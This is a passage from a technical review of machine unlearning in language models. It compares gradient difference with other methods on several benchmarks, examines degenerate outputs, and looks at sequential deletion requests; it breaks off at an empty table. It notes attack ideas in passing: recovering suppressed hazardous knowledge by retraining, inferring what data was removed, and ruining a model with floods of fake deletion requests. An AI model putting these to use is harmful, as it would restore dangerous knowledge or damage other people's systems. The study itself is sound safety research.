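Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions, and forget quality is the p-value of that test. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass. With $n$ questions, the formula in the paper works out to roughly

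$$p \approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40 on the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, and about 0.0000002 on the largest, which has 400. A model at the same distance from the retrained model can therefore pass on a small set and fail badly on a large one, so forget quality scores are not comparable across set sizes.

A model can also pass without matching the retrained model. A model that produces gibberish may give tiny, similar probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so have truth ratios like those of a model that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues note this problem and rely on the utility score to identify such models.

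### What happened on TOFU

Maini and colleagues used the training settings given earlier for all four of their methods. They tried three learning rates and kept the largest, because a rate ten times smaller barely changed the model.

Gradient ascent uses the same settings as gradient difference and lacks only the retain term, so comparing the two shows what that term adds. Methods that used retained data did better than gradient ascent alone, but none of the four methods produced a model that was both useful and hard to distinguish from the retrained model.

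When gradient difference removed 5% of the data from Llama-2-7B, ROUGE scores fell more on data closer to the forget set. The score on retained authors dropped sharply, along with the score on forgotten authors. The score on real authors dropped but stayed higher, and the score on world facts hardly changed. This gives some support to the worry that the method may not protect close neighbours of the forget set, since the sharpest unintended loss was on the kind of data that the retain term trains on.

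Because of the zig-zag path described earlier, how well the method appears to work depends on the pass at which the researchers stop. A baseline that trained the model to answer "I don't know" and also used retained data followed the same kind of path, but ascent alone did not.

On the 1% forget set, the models' usefulness looked stable, but they failed to forget. No baseline exceeded a forget quality of 0.01 on Llama-2-7B or 0.001 on the smaller Phi-1.5. With 40 questions, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions, so the unlearned models were far from matching the retrained one.

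Too little training could explain this result as well as a fault in the objective could. Forty questions in batches of 32 allow only about six to ten updates over five passes, and the learning rate was still rising during the first pass. No baseline reached a forget quality of 0.05 even with ten passes on Phi-1.5, but that is still at most about 20 updates. On the larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they had lost much of their usefulness, and some wrote gibberish after two passes.

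### News, novels and private details

TOFU's answers are short and uniform, and its forget set contains little text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used longer material. One task was to forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC news while keeping other BBC articles. The other was to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping articles about them from a fan encyclopedia. Both tasks used models with 7 billion weights. In the next table, the first two columns measure what the model still reproduces or knows from the forget set, and the last measures what it knows from the retain set. The privacy column compares the results of the same membership inference attack on the model and on the retrained model, and its ideal value is zero.

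| Model | Verbatim text | Knowledge to forget | Privacy leak | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | | |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
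| **Books** | | | | |
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Ascent with KL term | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |

On the news task, gradient difference came closer than any of the other seven methods to the retrained model's knowledge of the forgotten articles, scoring 31.0 against the retrained model's 33.1. But the model lost 51% of its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep, the same share it lost on the knowledge it was meant to forget. Its score on the forgotten articles seems to have ended up close to the retrained model's because it became worse at answering questions about news in general.

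The privacy score of 108.1 on news shows how far the ascent overshot. It means that the attack scored about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.47 on the retrained model. The attack identified the forgotten articles almost perfectly on the original model because they looked too familiar, and almost as clearly after gradient difference because they looked too unfamiliar. Gradient ascent had the best privacy score on news but scored zero on everything else.

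Lee and colleagues list gradient difference among the methods that led to "complete utility loss", but in their table it kept about half its score on news and about a sixth on books. The damage was still severe, and their stopping rule implies that it happened quickly. They checked each model after every pass and stopped after the first pass that left its retained knowledge below the retrained model's, or after ten passes. The original model began only 0.2 points above the retrained model on news and 7.6 points below it on books. The news model ended at 27.3, so nearly all of its drop must have happened in one pass. A checkpoint from the middle of that pass, which they did not test, might have scored quite differently.

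Gradient difference did worse on the same news task when Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) later ran it on a larger model, Llama-2-13B, in *UCD*. It scored zero on both the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep, while the retrained model scored 38 and 46 respectively. NPO with a retain loss scored 29 and 34, so not every method that trains on both datasets failed this way.

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a third benchmark, built around material that somebody might ask to remove. It has 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies with private details, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The private details include Social Security numbers from a range that can never belong to a real person. About half the documents in each group belong to the forget set. In the tests, the model continues a document and answers questions about it. A separate test,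 MMLU, measures general knowledge.

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran every method for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. On the model with 7 billion weights, gradient difference drove both forgetting scores to zero, but the scores on retained documents collapsed too. The retained scores later began to recover, and the researchers attribute this to the descent term retraining the model on those documents. The recovery resembles the second half of TOFU's zig-zag.

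Gradient difference succeeded only briefly against the membership attack. The attack was perfect at first, fell to the level of guessing as unlearning went on, and dropped below that level after the seventh pass, so the method overshot as it had on MUSE's news task. With NPO, the attack never fell to the level of guessing in ten passes. Gradient difference lowered MMLU scores less than ascent alone or ascent with a KL term, but more than NPO.

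LUME also supplied the data for a public contest. The contest overview, *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports that most entries struggled to remove the unwanted information completely while keeping the model useful. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the entry that came second of 26, which merged two separately unlearned models. It scored 0.944 on the combined task score and 0.487 overall. The team warns that overlap scores and membership attacks alone cannot show that unlearning worked. Gradient difference is bad at removing information while keeping the model useful, but other methods struggle with this too.

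### First or last of eight

The clearest case of a ranking that depends on the scoring comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software package for unlearning experiments. They compared eight methods for removing 10% of TOFU from Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model than those in the original benchmark. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership attacks on the unlearned model match those on the retrained model. For the attacks, they had GPT-4 generate more invented authors that no model had trained on.

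| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and RMU scrambles a model's internal representation of the unwanted text. Gradient difference ranks first of the eight methods on the combined score that leaves out privacy, but last once privacy is included. Both combined scores are harmonic means, so a privacy score near zero brings the score that includes it close to zero.

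The reversal comes from the forgetting scores. The retrained model scores only 0.31, because a model that never saw the authors can still predict some of the answers' phrasing and prefer some true answers to false ones. Gradient difference, at 0.97, removed far more than retraining would have, so its higher score is worse if the goal is to match the retrained model.

But the way Dorna and colleagues chose the settings made this outcome likely. For gradient difference, they tried five learning rates and four weights on the retain loss, from 1 to 10, and kept the run with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They deliberately left privacy out of that choice because a developer has no retrained model to compare with. However, the retrained model would score about 0.47 by the same formula, far below the 0.87 that gradient difference reached. Choosing the highest score therefore favors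 runs that overshoot the retrained model, and any of the other 19 runs that came closer to it by forgetting less would have been rejected.

The selection process doesn't fully explain gradient difference's result. SimNPO models were selected in the same kind of way, yet the chosen one had a forgetting score of 0.32, almost exactly the retrained model's. SimNPO's objective seems to make it harder to forget too much, at least on this task. Tuning gradient difference produces models that forget almost everything, and the selection rule picks one of them. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model during tuning can greatly change the ranking.

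They also tested the measures by training 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in various forms, and 30 comparable models without those facts. They then measured how often each score ranks a model that knows the facts above one that doesn't, where guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. The truth ratio reached 0.95 and ROUGE 0.79. Small differences in ROUGE are therefore weak evidence that one method forgets more than another, including in the results on MUSE and LUME and in several newer papers.

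### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the main benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. It applies to ordinary published models, so there is no retrained version to compare with. A method succeeds if it lowers the model's score on these questions without reducing its other abilities.

Dorna and colleagues include both WMDP and gradient difference in their software, but their published scores for the eight methods come only from TOFU. Gradient difference came first in the ranking that excludes privacy, which is the closer of their two rankings to what a safety team would want. Applying that result to weapons knowledge would be risky, because TOFU's forget set contains exactly the facts being tested, while a sample of weapons documents covers only part of what the model must forget. Gradient difference's utility score of 0.79, compared with 0.99 for NPO, would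 also be a substantial loss for a general-purpose model.

Knowledge that unlearning has suppressed can return after further training, which is a particular concern when somebody has a motive to recover it.

All these scores are for text models. The survey by Lizzo and Heck lists unlearning in multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, as an open problem, and results from author quizzes are poor evidence of how the method would behave in those models.

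### Its standing in 2026

The TOFU and MUSE scores from 2024 are for Llama-2 and other models of that period. In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested gradient difference again, on Llama-2-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B. They used TOFU and a set of 8,000 scientific abstracts in 20 subject categories. They had the models forget 400 examples from TOFU and one whole category of 400 abstracts.

DareU trains a classifier to recognise whose data an answer came from, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the forgotten source. The DareU paper compares methods using a "tug-of-war" score, which takes one minus the ROUGE gap from the retrained model on each set of questions and multiplies the results. A model that matches the retrained one scores 1. Unlike a plain forgetting score, this score penalises a method for forgetting too much.

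| Method | Llama-2, TOFU | Llama-2, abstracts | Qwen3, TOFU | Qwen3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 0.439 | 0.028 | 0.385 |
| Gradient difference | 0.614 | 0.532 | 0.406 | 0.558 |
| Training on the retain set only | 0.563 | 0.482 | 0.702 | 0.530 |
| NPO | 0.239 | 0.528 | 0.638 | 0.506 |
| SCRUB | 0.219 | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.465 |
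| DareU | 0.816 | 0.622 | 0.797 | 0.660 |

Gradient difference came second in three of the four experiments, behind DareU each time. This record is better than its reputation, although its lead over the next method on the abstracts was smaller than the variation between runs. On Llama-2 with TOFU, its ROUGE score on the forget set was 0.42, close to the retrained model's 0.38, but its score on the retained authors was 0.60, well below the retrained model's 0.92.

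The exception is Qwen3 on TOFU, where gradient difference did worse than leaving the model alone. Its score had a standard deviation of 0.25 over three runs with identical settings, compared with 0.02 for NPO. Training on the retain set alone scored 0.70, so the ascent seems to have done more harm than good. The comparison isn't exact, because retain-only training used all 3,600 retained examples while gradient difference used a sample of 400.

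Gradient difference scores better than NPO in the Llama-2 column, but NPO scores better in the Qwen3 column for TOFU. With three runs per cell and two datasets, these results are weak evidence for choosing either method over the other.

### Whether the baseline gets a fair chance

Researchers who propose a new method have more reason to tune it than to tune its competitors, and in some of these comparisons the effort was clearly unequal. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values of the main setting in their own method and reported the best. For gradient difference, they followed the published code from the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, although their model was larger than any used in either benchmark. Gradient difference scored zero on the news task, which shows that those settings do not carry over to the larger model but is much weaker evidence of how well the method could do there.

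Lu and colleagues did more to tune their baselines. They searched four learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, to find the best result for each baseline. On the abstracts, they ran gradient difference at 0.0001, the lowest of the four, so a lower rate might have worked better. The search they describe does not cover the weight on the retain loss. They also adjusted DareU's batch size and number of update steps for different datasets and models. On TOFU with Llama-2, one run of DareU takes as long as eight runs of gradient difference, which would be enough for a modest search over retain-loss weights.

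Of the settings tuned in these papers, the optimiser has the largest effect. Agarwal and colleagues varied it in the comparison described earlier. Their own method, SIMU, keeps the gradient-difference loss and the second-order optimiser, but in the feed-forward layers it updates only the neurons most responsible for the forgotten data. The scores below are their averages of forgetting, retained performance and resistance to a membership attack.

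| Model and benchmark | Ordinary optimiser | Second-order optimiser | SIMU | Share of SIMU's gain from the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU | 0.474 | 0.796 | 0.796 | nearly all |
| OLMo-1B, TOFU | 0.706 | 0.824 | 0.844 | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B, LUME | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.659 | 29% |
| OLMo-1B, LUME | 0.512 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 95% |

In three of the four cases, comparing SIMU only with the ordinary version would have led readers to credit the choice of neurons with an improvement that came mostly from the optimiser. For OLMo-1B on LUME, both runs used the same loss function, but changing the optimiser made a large difference. With the ordinary optimiser, the model still answered 37% of the questions about forgotten documents, and its score for continuing retained documents fell from 0.99 to 0.39. With the second-order optimiser, it answered none of the questions about forgotten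 documents and scored 0.92 on continuing retained ones.

These averages have the same weakness as the forgetting score in *OpenUnlearning*, because they always improve when knowledge of the forget set falls. They also improve when the score on the membership attack falls, however low it gets. On TOFU with Llama-2, the second-order version lowered that score from 0.76 to 0.22, and the whole drop counts as improvement in the average. Agarwal and colleagues do not compare the result with a retrained model, so the better average could hide more overshooting.

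Tuning therefore narrows the gap to newer methods, and sometimes closes it, on tests of forgetting and general usefulness. It has not done so reliably on tests of closeness to the retrained model. In their search over weights, Bu and colleagues found no setting that gave both good forgetting and good retention, and DareU kept a clear lead in the tug-of-war score after the search over learning rates.

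Dorna and colleagues publicly released the model checkpoints from *OpenUnlearning*, which would allow a more direct test. Another team could choose among the gradient-difference runs by closeness to the retrained model instead of by maximum forgetting. Developers could not do this in practice, because they would not have the retrained model, but it would put an upper limit on what tuning the learning rate and the retain weight can achieve. If even the best of the 20 runs scored far below SimNPO on privacy, poor tuning within that range could not explain the gap.

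## What the unlearned models write

A model can get a low overlap score on the forget questions by giving a wrong answer in fluent English or by repeating one word until the output ends. Benchmarks average both kinds of output into a single number. Reading the generated text shows which one occurred, and also reveals damage that some scores don't reflect.

### Kinds of failure

Lu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B on a TOFU question about which of Edward Patrick Sullivan's books most clearly shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the right title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*. The retrained model, which had never been trained on anything about Sullivan, used almost the same sentence but named a book called *The X-Ray of Shadows*. A collapsed model wrote "keen keen keen keen" and kept repeating the word.

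The most obvious failure is repeating one token, which can begin partway through an answer. Maini and colleagues took a model that had been through two passes of gradient ascent with a KL term and asked it about the next career step of Raven Marais, another invented author. The answer began by mentioning a successful "Marais Marauders series behind" and then continued "running running running".

Models probably enter such loops easily because their input differs between training and use. During unlearning, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. When it generates an answer, it predicts from its own output, so one odd word can make the same word more likely at the next position. Maini and colleagues also had their models choose the most probable token every time, so random sampling could not break a loop.

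Models can also repeat whole sentences. After NPO, one of Lu and colleagues' models first called civil engineering a highly respected profession, then alternated "Moreover" with "It instilled a sense of discipline." Each sentence is grammatical, so checking them one at a time would reveal no problem.

Some outputs are fragments with no repetition. A model unlearned with SCRUB produced strings such as "D R R. T A: D.A- B.", which contain so few words that none repeats, so a test for repetition might not flag them.

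Fluent but invented answers are harder to judge. *The X-Ray of Shadows* doesn't exist, but the retrained model also invents books, so this answer counts as correct unlearning when the question is about a forgotten author. When the question is about an author the model should still know, the same kind of answer is damage. Some invented answers also go further than missing knowledge would explain. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* describes a method that trains a helper model on the forget set and subtracts its raw scores from those of the main model. After ten passes, the combined model denied that Isaac Newton had ever existed and called him a fictional character. The paper counts this answer as successful forgetting, though a model that had merely missed some documents about Newton would have little reason to give it.

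The last kind of failure is a wrong answer to a question unrelated to the unlearning request. Maini and colleagues note that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama's life incorrectly. The answer may be fluent, so only a reader who knows the facts will notice the error.

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer but doesn't score what the model writes instead. A model can meet this objective by inventing a book or by repeating "keen", so whether its text stays readable depends on what else happens to the weights. Lu and colleagues argue that ascent actively favours gibberish. They scored the three answers about Sullivan by their log-likelihood under the original model and got −0.007 for the right answer, −0.998 for the retrained model's invention and −1.5 for "keen keen". The gibberish scored lowest, but ascent doesn't compare answers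 this way.

### How often each method produced gibberish

None of those samples came from gradient difference itself, but Lu and colleagues did include it when they removed 10% of TOFU (400 questions) from Llama-2-7B and counted gibberish in the answers to all of those questions. The other two columns give ROUGE, the overlap with the correct wording.

| Method | Gibberish | ROUGE, forget questions | ROUGE, retained questions |
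|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0% | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Retrained model | 0% | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0.419 | 0.601 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.268 | 0.302 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| SCuReNewton | 10.75% | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| DareU | 4.08% | 0.407 | 0.797 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0% | 0.028 | 0.804 |

SCuReNewton is a second-order method.

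The contrast between 100% and 0% is the best evidence that a retain term can prevent collapse. Gradient ascent and gradient difference each ran for one pass at the same learning rate, so the retain term was the main difference between them. The comparison with NPO and SCRUB is much less fair because both made three passes. Gradient difference might have given quite different results after three passes.

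Lu and colleagues do not say whether they detected gibberish by hand, by a rule or with another model. They only label their samples as showing severely repeated tokens, high fragmentation, repeated sentences or repeated phrases. The sample for their own method, DareU, is a list of geology books with titles such as "Street Geology" and several variations on "Karachi Karst". Apart from some stray capitals, a reader could take it for a poor attempt at an answer. If that counts as gibberish, the definition was broad, which makes the zero rate for gradient difference more convincing and the lower non-zero rates less alarming.

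They also report zero variation between their three runs. That can't be right for NPO, because 23.58% of 400 answers is about 94.3, which isn't a whole number. The figure must combine several runs, and the real variation between them is unknown.

An average overlap score can hide opposite faults. If SCRUB's gibberish answers to the forget questions scored about zero, the remaining 55% must have averaged about 0.49, above the retrained model's 0.381, to give its overall score of 0.268. SCRUB would then have broken some answers and left too much knowledge in the others, although its overall score suggests moderate over-forgetting.

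Gradient difference produced no gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors, but it still harmed the model, whose overlap score on the retained authors fell by a third. Lu and colleagues did not count gibberish in answers about the retained authors. Since the answers about forgotten authors were readable, the drop probably comes mostly from fluent mistakes, which a user would find harder to spot than gibberish.

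The readable answers about forgotten authors also partly resembled the answers from before unlearning. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whose data an answer came from. Its average score for the forgotten authors was 0.74 before unlearning, 0.55 after gradient difference and 0.01 after gradient ascent alone. Part of the 0.55 may come from answers that repeat the author's name from the question.

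Other evidence suggests that the zero depends on the setup. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish on all four of TOFU's question sets after only two passes, even with methods that use retain data, but they do not break this down by method. In Lu and colleagues' own experiments on Qwen3-8B, gradient difference averaged 0.281 on the forget questions, with a standard deviation of 0.190 over three runs. Given that spread, at least one run must have scored 0.17 or less, which is less than half the retrained model's score. That run may well have collapsed, but Lu and colleagues give no gibberish rates for Qwen3.

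### Prompts that the retain data does not cover

A retain term can also keep answers readable on prompts that resemble the retain data while the model gets worse on other prompts. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* gives a small example, using gradient ascent with a KL term. The forget set covered Isaac Newton, the retain set covered Aristotle, and neither covered the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The researchers asked the model when and where each man was born.

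After one pass, all three answers were still correct. After five, the model declined to answer about Newton, as intended, and still placed Aristotle's birth in Stagira in 384 BCE. But it also said it didn't know when or where Hinton was born. A developer who tested only the forget and retain questions would have called the run a success. After ten passes, all three answers broke down. The Aristotle answer began correctly with "born in 384 BCE" and then turned into "Christmas Christmas Christmas".

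Newton was born on Christmas Day, and the original model had said so in its answer. A word from the text being unlearned therefore appeared in the unlearned model's answers about everyone else. One hand-picked example isn't enough to show that this is common, but an outsider who saw that output would have a clue to what somebody had tried to remove.

Gradient difference itself failed most clearly when the retain set overlapped with the forget set. Lu and colleagues added 400 paraphrased forget examples to the retain set and repeated the experiment on Llama-2. Each cell below gives ROUGE on the forget questions, the retained questions and a separate test set.

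| Method | Ordinary retain set | With paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.38 / 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.91 / 0.77 |
| Training on the retain set only | 0.77 / 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.88 / 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 / 0.60 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.29 / 0.32 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.32 / 0.47 |

Because the paraphrases let the retrained model learn the same facts in other words, correct unlearning should have changed rather little. Training on the retain set alone came very close to that result. Gradient difference scored 0.003 on the forget questions, close to pure ascent. An ordinary English answer of any length would share a few small words with the correct one, so a score that low almost certainly means broken or empty output. The retain term did not prevent the collapse here or keep it from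 showing on the test questions, which the model also failed.

Gradient conflict is the obvious explanation, since the two halves of the loss now push the model in opposite directions on nearly the same sentences, but it may not be the whole explanation. Training used only as many retained examples as forgotten ones, so if the retained examples were sampled at random, only about a tenth of them would have been paraphrases. The case is realistic, because a person who asks a company to remove an article will often have been the subject of other articles that say the same things.

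The damage was milder in TOFU, where it showed in the text but not in the probabilities. While gradient difference removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, the overlap score on questions about real authors fell even where the probability of the right answer, measured relative to a few listed alternatives, did not. The model could still rank the right answer above the alternatives, but it had stopped writing it. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU measure the same sort of ranking, so they may understate how much damage a user would notice.

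### Forgetting one digit

The damage from unlearning is easy to see in image generators. *UNO* trained a small generator on handwritten digits and tried to make it forget the digit 1. The generator turns a pair of random numbers into an image, so each digit occupies a region of a plane. The researchers tried ascent alone, then tried alternating ascent steps with descent steps on the other nine digits, a method closely related to gradient difference.

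After five steps of either method, a classifier detected essentially no 1s among the generated images. After 49 steps, both methods had also removed the other nine digits. The paper describes what remained after pure ascent as the complement of the 1s.

The researchers measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. The original generator scored 20.7. Pure ascent raised this to 612.3 and the alternating method to 266.9. Descent on the retained digits therefore limited the harm, but the digits were still unrecognisable. The researchers also tried to make a larger face generator forget men, but both methods became numerically unstable and produced white images.

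A collapsed generator can do well on tests that measure only the unwanted digit. Besides counting 1s, *UNO* ran a relearning attack, which retrains each unlearned model on 20 images of the forgotten digit for 50 steps and checks how many 1s come back. No 1s came back after pure ascent, the best result of any method in the test, probably because the generator could hardly draw anything by then. Each result comes from a single attack run, so small differences between the other methods mean little.

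The paper's own method, which changes the objective, produced a better outcome. Random inputs that had produced a 1 now produced mostly 8s, followed by 3s, and the other digits hardly changed. In the original generator, the region for 1 shares its longest border with the region for 8. Like *The X-Ray of Shadows*, these 8s are well-formed outputs that no longer contain what the model was trained to forget.

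### Why a score of zero is too low

Papers often report low overlap on the forget questions as a success, and the lower the better. The Sullivan question shows why this is a mistake. The correct answer has 38 words:

- It begins with the influence of the father's profession, which the question had already mentioned.
- It then names the book.
- It ends with a clause about a character who is a physician.

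The retrained model's answer names the wrong book and leaves out the physician. Even so, it contains 14 of the 38 words in the same order, an overlap of about 0.37. The retrained model averaged 0.38 over all 400 forget questions. Most of that overlap comes from grammar and words in the question, so a model can reach it without information about the author.

A model that scores 0.00 has therefore lost the facts and also stopped repeating the question's terms or forming the sentence anyone would use to answer it. Liu and colleagues warned that this reveals that data was deleted. The model that learned to say "I don't know" produced no gibberish, but its score of 0.028 is about as far from the retrained model's, and Lu and colleagues point out that the refusals also make it obvious whose data was unlearned.

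Gradient difference passed this test on Llama-2. It also came close to the retrained model on reworded versions of the forget questions, scoring 0.33 against 0.35. It failed elsewhere, including on the Harry Potter task in MUSE, where it scored zero.

Developers can estimate the floor without the retrained model by asking the model about comparable people who were not in its training data. Jang and colleagues' stopping rule uses unseen text similarly. A forget score far below that estimate is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

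### Detecting unlearning from the outputs

Even readable answers can reveal that a model has undergone unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to decide whether a model had been unlearned, based on either the text of a response or the model's internal activations just before the output. The experiments used WMDP's questions on hazardous subjects for the forget side and MMLU's general questions for the retain side.

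The responses of the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B differed clearly on the hazardous questions when the researchers measured how unlikely each response was according to GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. The shift was subtle on the general questions. The classifier could still detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

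For a member of the public using a chatbot, the risk is smaller than that figure suggests. Chen and colleagues found that the traces on unrelated questions are strongest in the activations, which only someone with access to the weights can read. But a user can ask the same model hundreds of questions and combine the verdicts, so even a weak signal in each response might be enough.

A classifier trained to detect unlearning from one model's activations also worked well on other models unlearned with RMU, which scrambles a model's representation of unwanted text. An attacker therefore may not need the original version of a suspect model. Output statistics could also indicate whether a question belonged to the forget set. These results suggest that an attacker could first detect that a model has been altered and then search for the subject it was meant to forget.

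*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations test whether an attacker can still extract the forgotten knowledge, but an attacker who extracts nothing may still be able to infer what the developer removed. The paper describes FUMA, a test for traces of the removed data that uses the model's losses and gradients on individual examples. This requires more access than reading the model's answers, since losses depend on its probabilities and gradients on its weights.

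Chen and colleagues' detection results are for RMU and NPO, so they don't establish how easy gradient difference would be to detect. A run that leaves the model repeating tokens can be detected without a classifier, but one like the Llama-2 run, with readable answers and an overlap score near the retrained model's, would be much harder to detect.

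## What happens when unlearning requests arrive one after another

Most of the damage described so far came from running too many steps on a single forget set. A deployed model faces a different problem, because each new request brings a new forget set, and the developer has to apply it to a model that earlier requests have already altered. If $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $F_k$ is the forget set in request $k$, the model after that request is

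$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, F_k)$$

The standard of comparison also changes. After 100 requests, the standard is a model retrained without any of the 100 forget sets, so damage from the first request still counts.

Developers cannot always avoid this by handling requests in batches. Lee and colleagues give an example based on European data protection law, which allows 30 days to act on a request. If Alice asks for removal and Bob asks 31 days later, the developer has to unlearn Alice's data before Bob's request arrives.

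Small losses could add up quickly. If every request removed 1% of the model's remaining ability, the loss would be hard to detect in a test with one request, but the model would have 37% of its original ability left after 100 requests and 5% after 300. The measured results are much less regular.

### Three hundred requests in a row

The longest test is in *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-4o write 600 synthetic records: 200 profiles of invented people, 200 imitations of copyrighted papers and code, and 200 pieces of harmful text such as rumours and conspiracy theories. They trained five existing models on all 600, then asked each model to forget 300 of them, one record at a time. The retain set was the remaining records, so it shrank from 600 to 300.

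Their best-known curve shows Llama-3-8B going through 100 unlearning requests. Accuracy on both the forgotten and the retained records fell rapidly within about 25 requests, whereas a single round of unlearning had little effect. But the curve is for gradient ascent, which has no retain term. The comparison may also confuse the effect of more requests with the effect of more updates, since 100 separate requests need at least 100 updates and a single round may need only a few.

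The results for gradient difference are in the paper's tables, which give scores after every 60 requests. Xu and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, its ROUGE overlap and the share of tokens predicted correctly, and take the geometric mean of the three. Write $F$ for the unlearned model's mean on the forget set and $F^*$ for the retrained model's. The forgetting score is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - |F/F^* - 1|\bigr)$$

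and the retention score is the same calculation on the retain set. Both reward closeness to the retrained model. If the retrained model has a mean of 0.6, an unlearned model at 0.3 has forgotten too much and one at 0.9 too little, and both score 0.5. A collapsed model scores about zero.

The next table gives the forgetting and retention scores for gradient difference. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the retrained model's accuracy in brackets.

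| Model | After 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | GSM8K after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 69.3 (84.8) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 20.0 (27.3) |
| Yi-6B | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 17.6 (38.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 47.1 (58.8) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 1.1 (76.4) |

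Only Qwen3-14B appears to have degraded steadily as requests accumulated. Llama-3-8B, the model in the well-known curve, had collapsed by request 60 and then improved over the next 240 requests. Yi-6B hardly changed. With gradient ascent alone, all five models scored zero on GSM8K after 300 requests, and no forgetting or retention score was above 0.03.

The retain term probably explains the recovery, as it may have done within single requests on TOFU and LUME. However, the recovery was uneven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct ended with 69% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, close to the retrained model's 75%, but it scored at about chance on MMLU and solved almost no mathematics problems.

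There are two reasons for some caution about the scores. Xu and colleagues did not train a reference model for every stage, and estimated the intermediate values by linear interpolation between two measured points. This could shift a score slightly but could not turn 0.01 into 0.55. The tables also don't include a model that has unlearned nothing, so it isn't clear how much of a score like 0.87 a model would get without any unlearning.

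They also point out that someone could attack a competitor's model by posing as many different users and filing a burst of deletion requests. If the developer used plain ascent, a few dozen requests might be enough to ruin the model.

### Three and four larger requests

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, used fewer and larger requests. In one experiment, they applied unlearning to Llama-2-7B on TOFU's three forget sets in turn, with 40, 200 and 400 questions. The methods that use retain data also trained on one example to keep for every example to forget. They counted an answer as correct if its meaning, as measured by a separate language model, was closer to the true answer than to any wrong alternative.

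Each cell below gives accuracy on the questions to forget, on retained authors and on real authors. Before unlearning, these accuracies were about 85%, 86% and 89%.

| Method | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
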